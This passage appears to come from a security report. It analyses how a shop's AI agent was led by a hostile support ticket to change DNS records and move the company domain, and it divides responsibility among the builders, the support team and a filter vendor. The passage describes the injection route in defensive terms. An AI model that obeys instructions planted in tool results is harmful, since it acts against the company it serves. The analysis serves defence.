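Excluding a condition from a test becomes misleading when customers will use the product under that condition. Suppose a vendor tests a filter assuming that the agent's tools work correctly, a common assumption in research, and then advertises that the filter "stops prompt injection" in companies with dozens of internal servers. A buyer would reasonably think the filter protects against a tampered ticket. The vendor should state the assumption beside the success rate, since a buyer may never read the technical paper.

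Exclusions can also leave a gap between two suppliers, even when both describe their products accurately. A server's vendor may leave hostile text for the agent's developer to handle, while the developer assumes that approved servers return sound data. A deployer who buys both products then has no protection against a false result. Only the deployer has both suppliers' documents, so the deployer has to compare them and either add the missing protection or narrow the agent's permissions until the risk is tolerable.

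The shop could have found the gap in its own defenses by asking the filter's vendor whether the filter reads results from servers on the trusted list, whether it covers every type of tool the agent uses, and whether the vendor had tested it against a server that returned false data in the correct format. If the vendor had answered no to all three, the filter might still have been good for web pages and email, but the shop would have known not to rely on it for tickets.

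### Dividing the work at the shop

None of the published guidance assigns duties for a case as specific as the shop's. The table is an original analysis. It assigns each task to the party with the information and authority to do it. "Builders" means the team that built and connected the agent.

| Condition of the ticket server | Prevention | Detection | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relaying:** a customer files a hostile ticket | Support team marks customers' words; builders make the harness treat them as untrusted | Filter vendor supports checks on tool results; builders turn them on | Builders restrict DNS changes and deployments |
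| **Misconfigured:** a stranger edits tickets under an employee's name | Support team checks callers and permissions | Support team tests its access rules and reviews unusual edits | Builders keep the same restrictions; support team corrects the records |
| **Compromised:** an attacker controls the server's code | Support team protects credentials, pins versions and installs security fixes | Platform team compares the code with the approved version from another machine; builders check important values against a second source | Builders keep the same restrictions and disconnect the server; support team replaces its credentials |

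The builders appear in every cell of the last column because they control what the agent may do. The agent can't tell from a ticket which condition the server is in, so the builders' restrictions have to work even when nobody knows. This is the strongest reason to give them the largest share of the responsibility. The support team is still responsible for securing its server, because restrictions on the agent won't protect the employees who read the same false tickets.

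Responsibility for prevention depends on how the hostile text gets into a ticket. The support team can't stop customers from writing hostile tickets without closing the system to them, so it shares the work of preventing these attacks with the builders. Within the shop, only the support team can stop strangers from editing tickets. If the company had bought its ticket system as an online service, the vendor would take over most of the support team's work on code and credentials, but the support team would still decide who may file and edit tickets.

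Once an attacker controls the server, the attack has to be detected from outside it. The platform team is a reasonable choice to run that check because it already runs other servers, though a security team would do as well if the organization had one.

The company's general security monitoring may not detect the attack, because the agent's calls use valid credentials. Anthropic points out that all seven examples in NIST's guidance on responding to security incidents begin with an attacker, and that the guidance on detection concentrates on unauthorised access and stolen credentials. Anthropic was concerned with agents that go wrong without any attack, but an agent that follows a hostile ticket looks just as normal in such monitoring. The builders therefore need to set alerts on the actions themselves, such as any change to the main domain.

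That guidance's definition of an incident covers events that occur "without lawful authority". Anthropic doubts that the definition fits an agent that misuses access its user gave it. A planted ticket is a clearer case, because the attacker had no authority to move the domain, even though the agent had permission. The shop should treat the planted ticket as a security incident, not just a faulty repair.

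In the attack through a customer's ticket, the builders made the most serious mistakes. They exempted a server that outsiders could write to, and they let the agent point DNS records to any address. The support team is less responsible, and how much less depends on whether it told the builders that customers could file tickets. The vendor's responsibility depends on what it claimed its filter could do. If a stranger had instead edited tickets because a login check was missing, the support team would be responsible for letting the stranger in, and the builders would still be responsible for how much damage a false ticket could do.

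For each cell with two names, the shop should also decide which team is responsible for the result. Otherwise each team may do its part without anyone checking that the parts work together.
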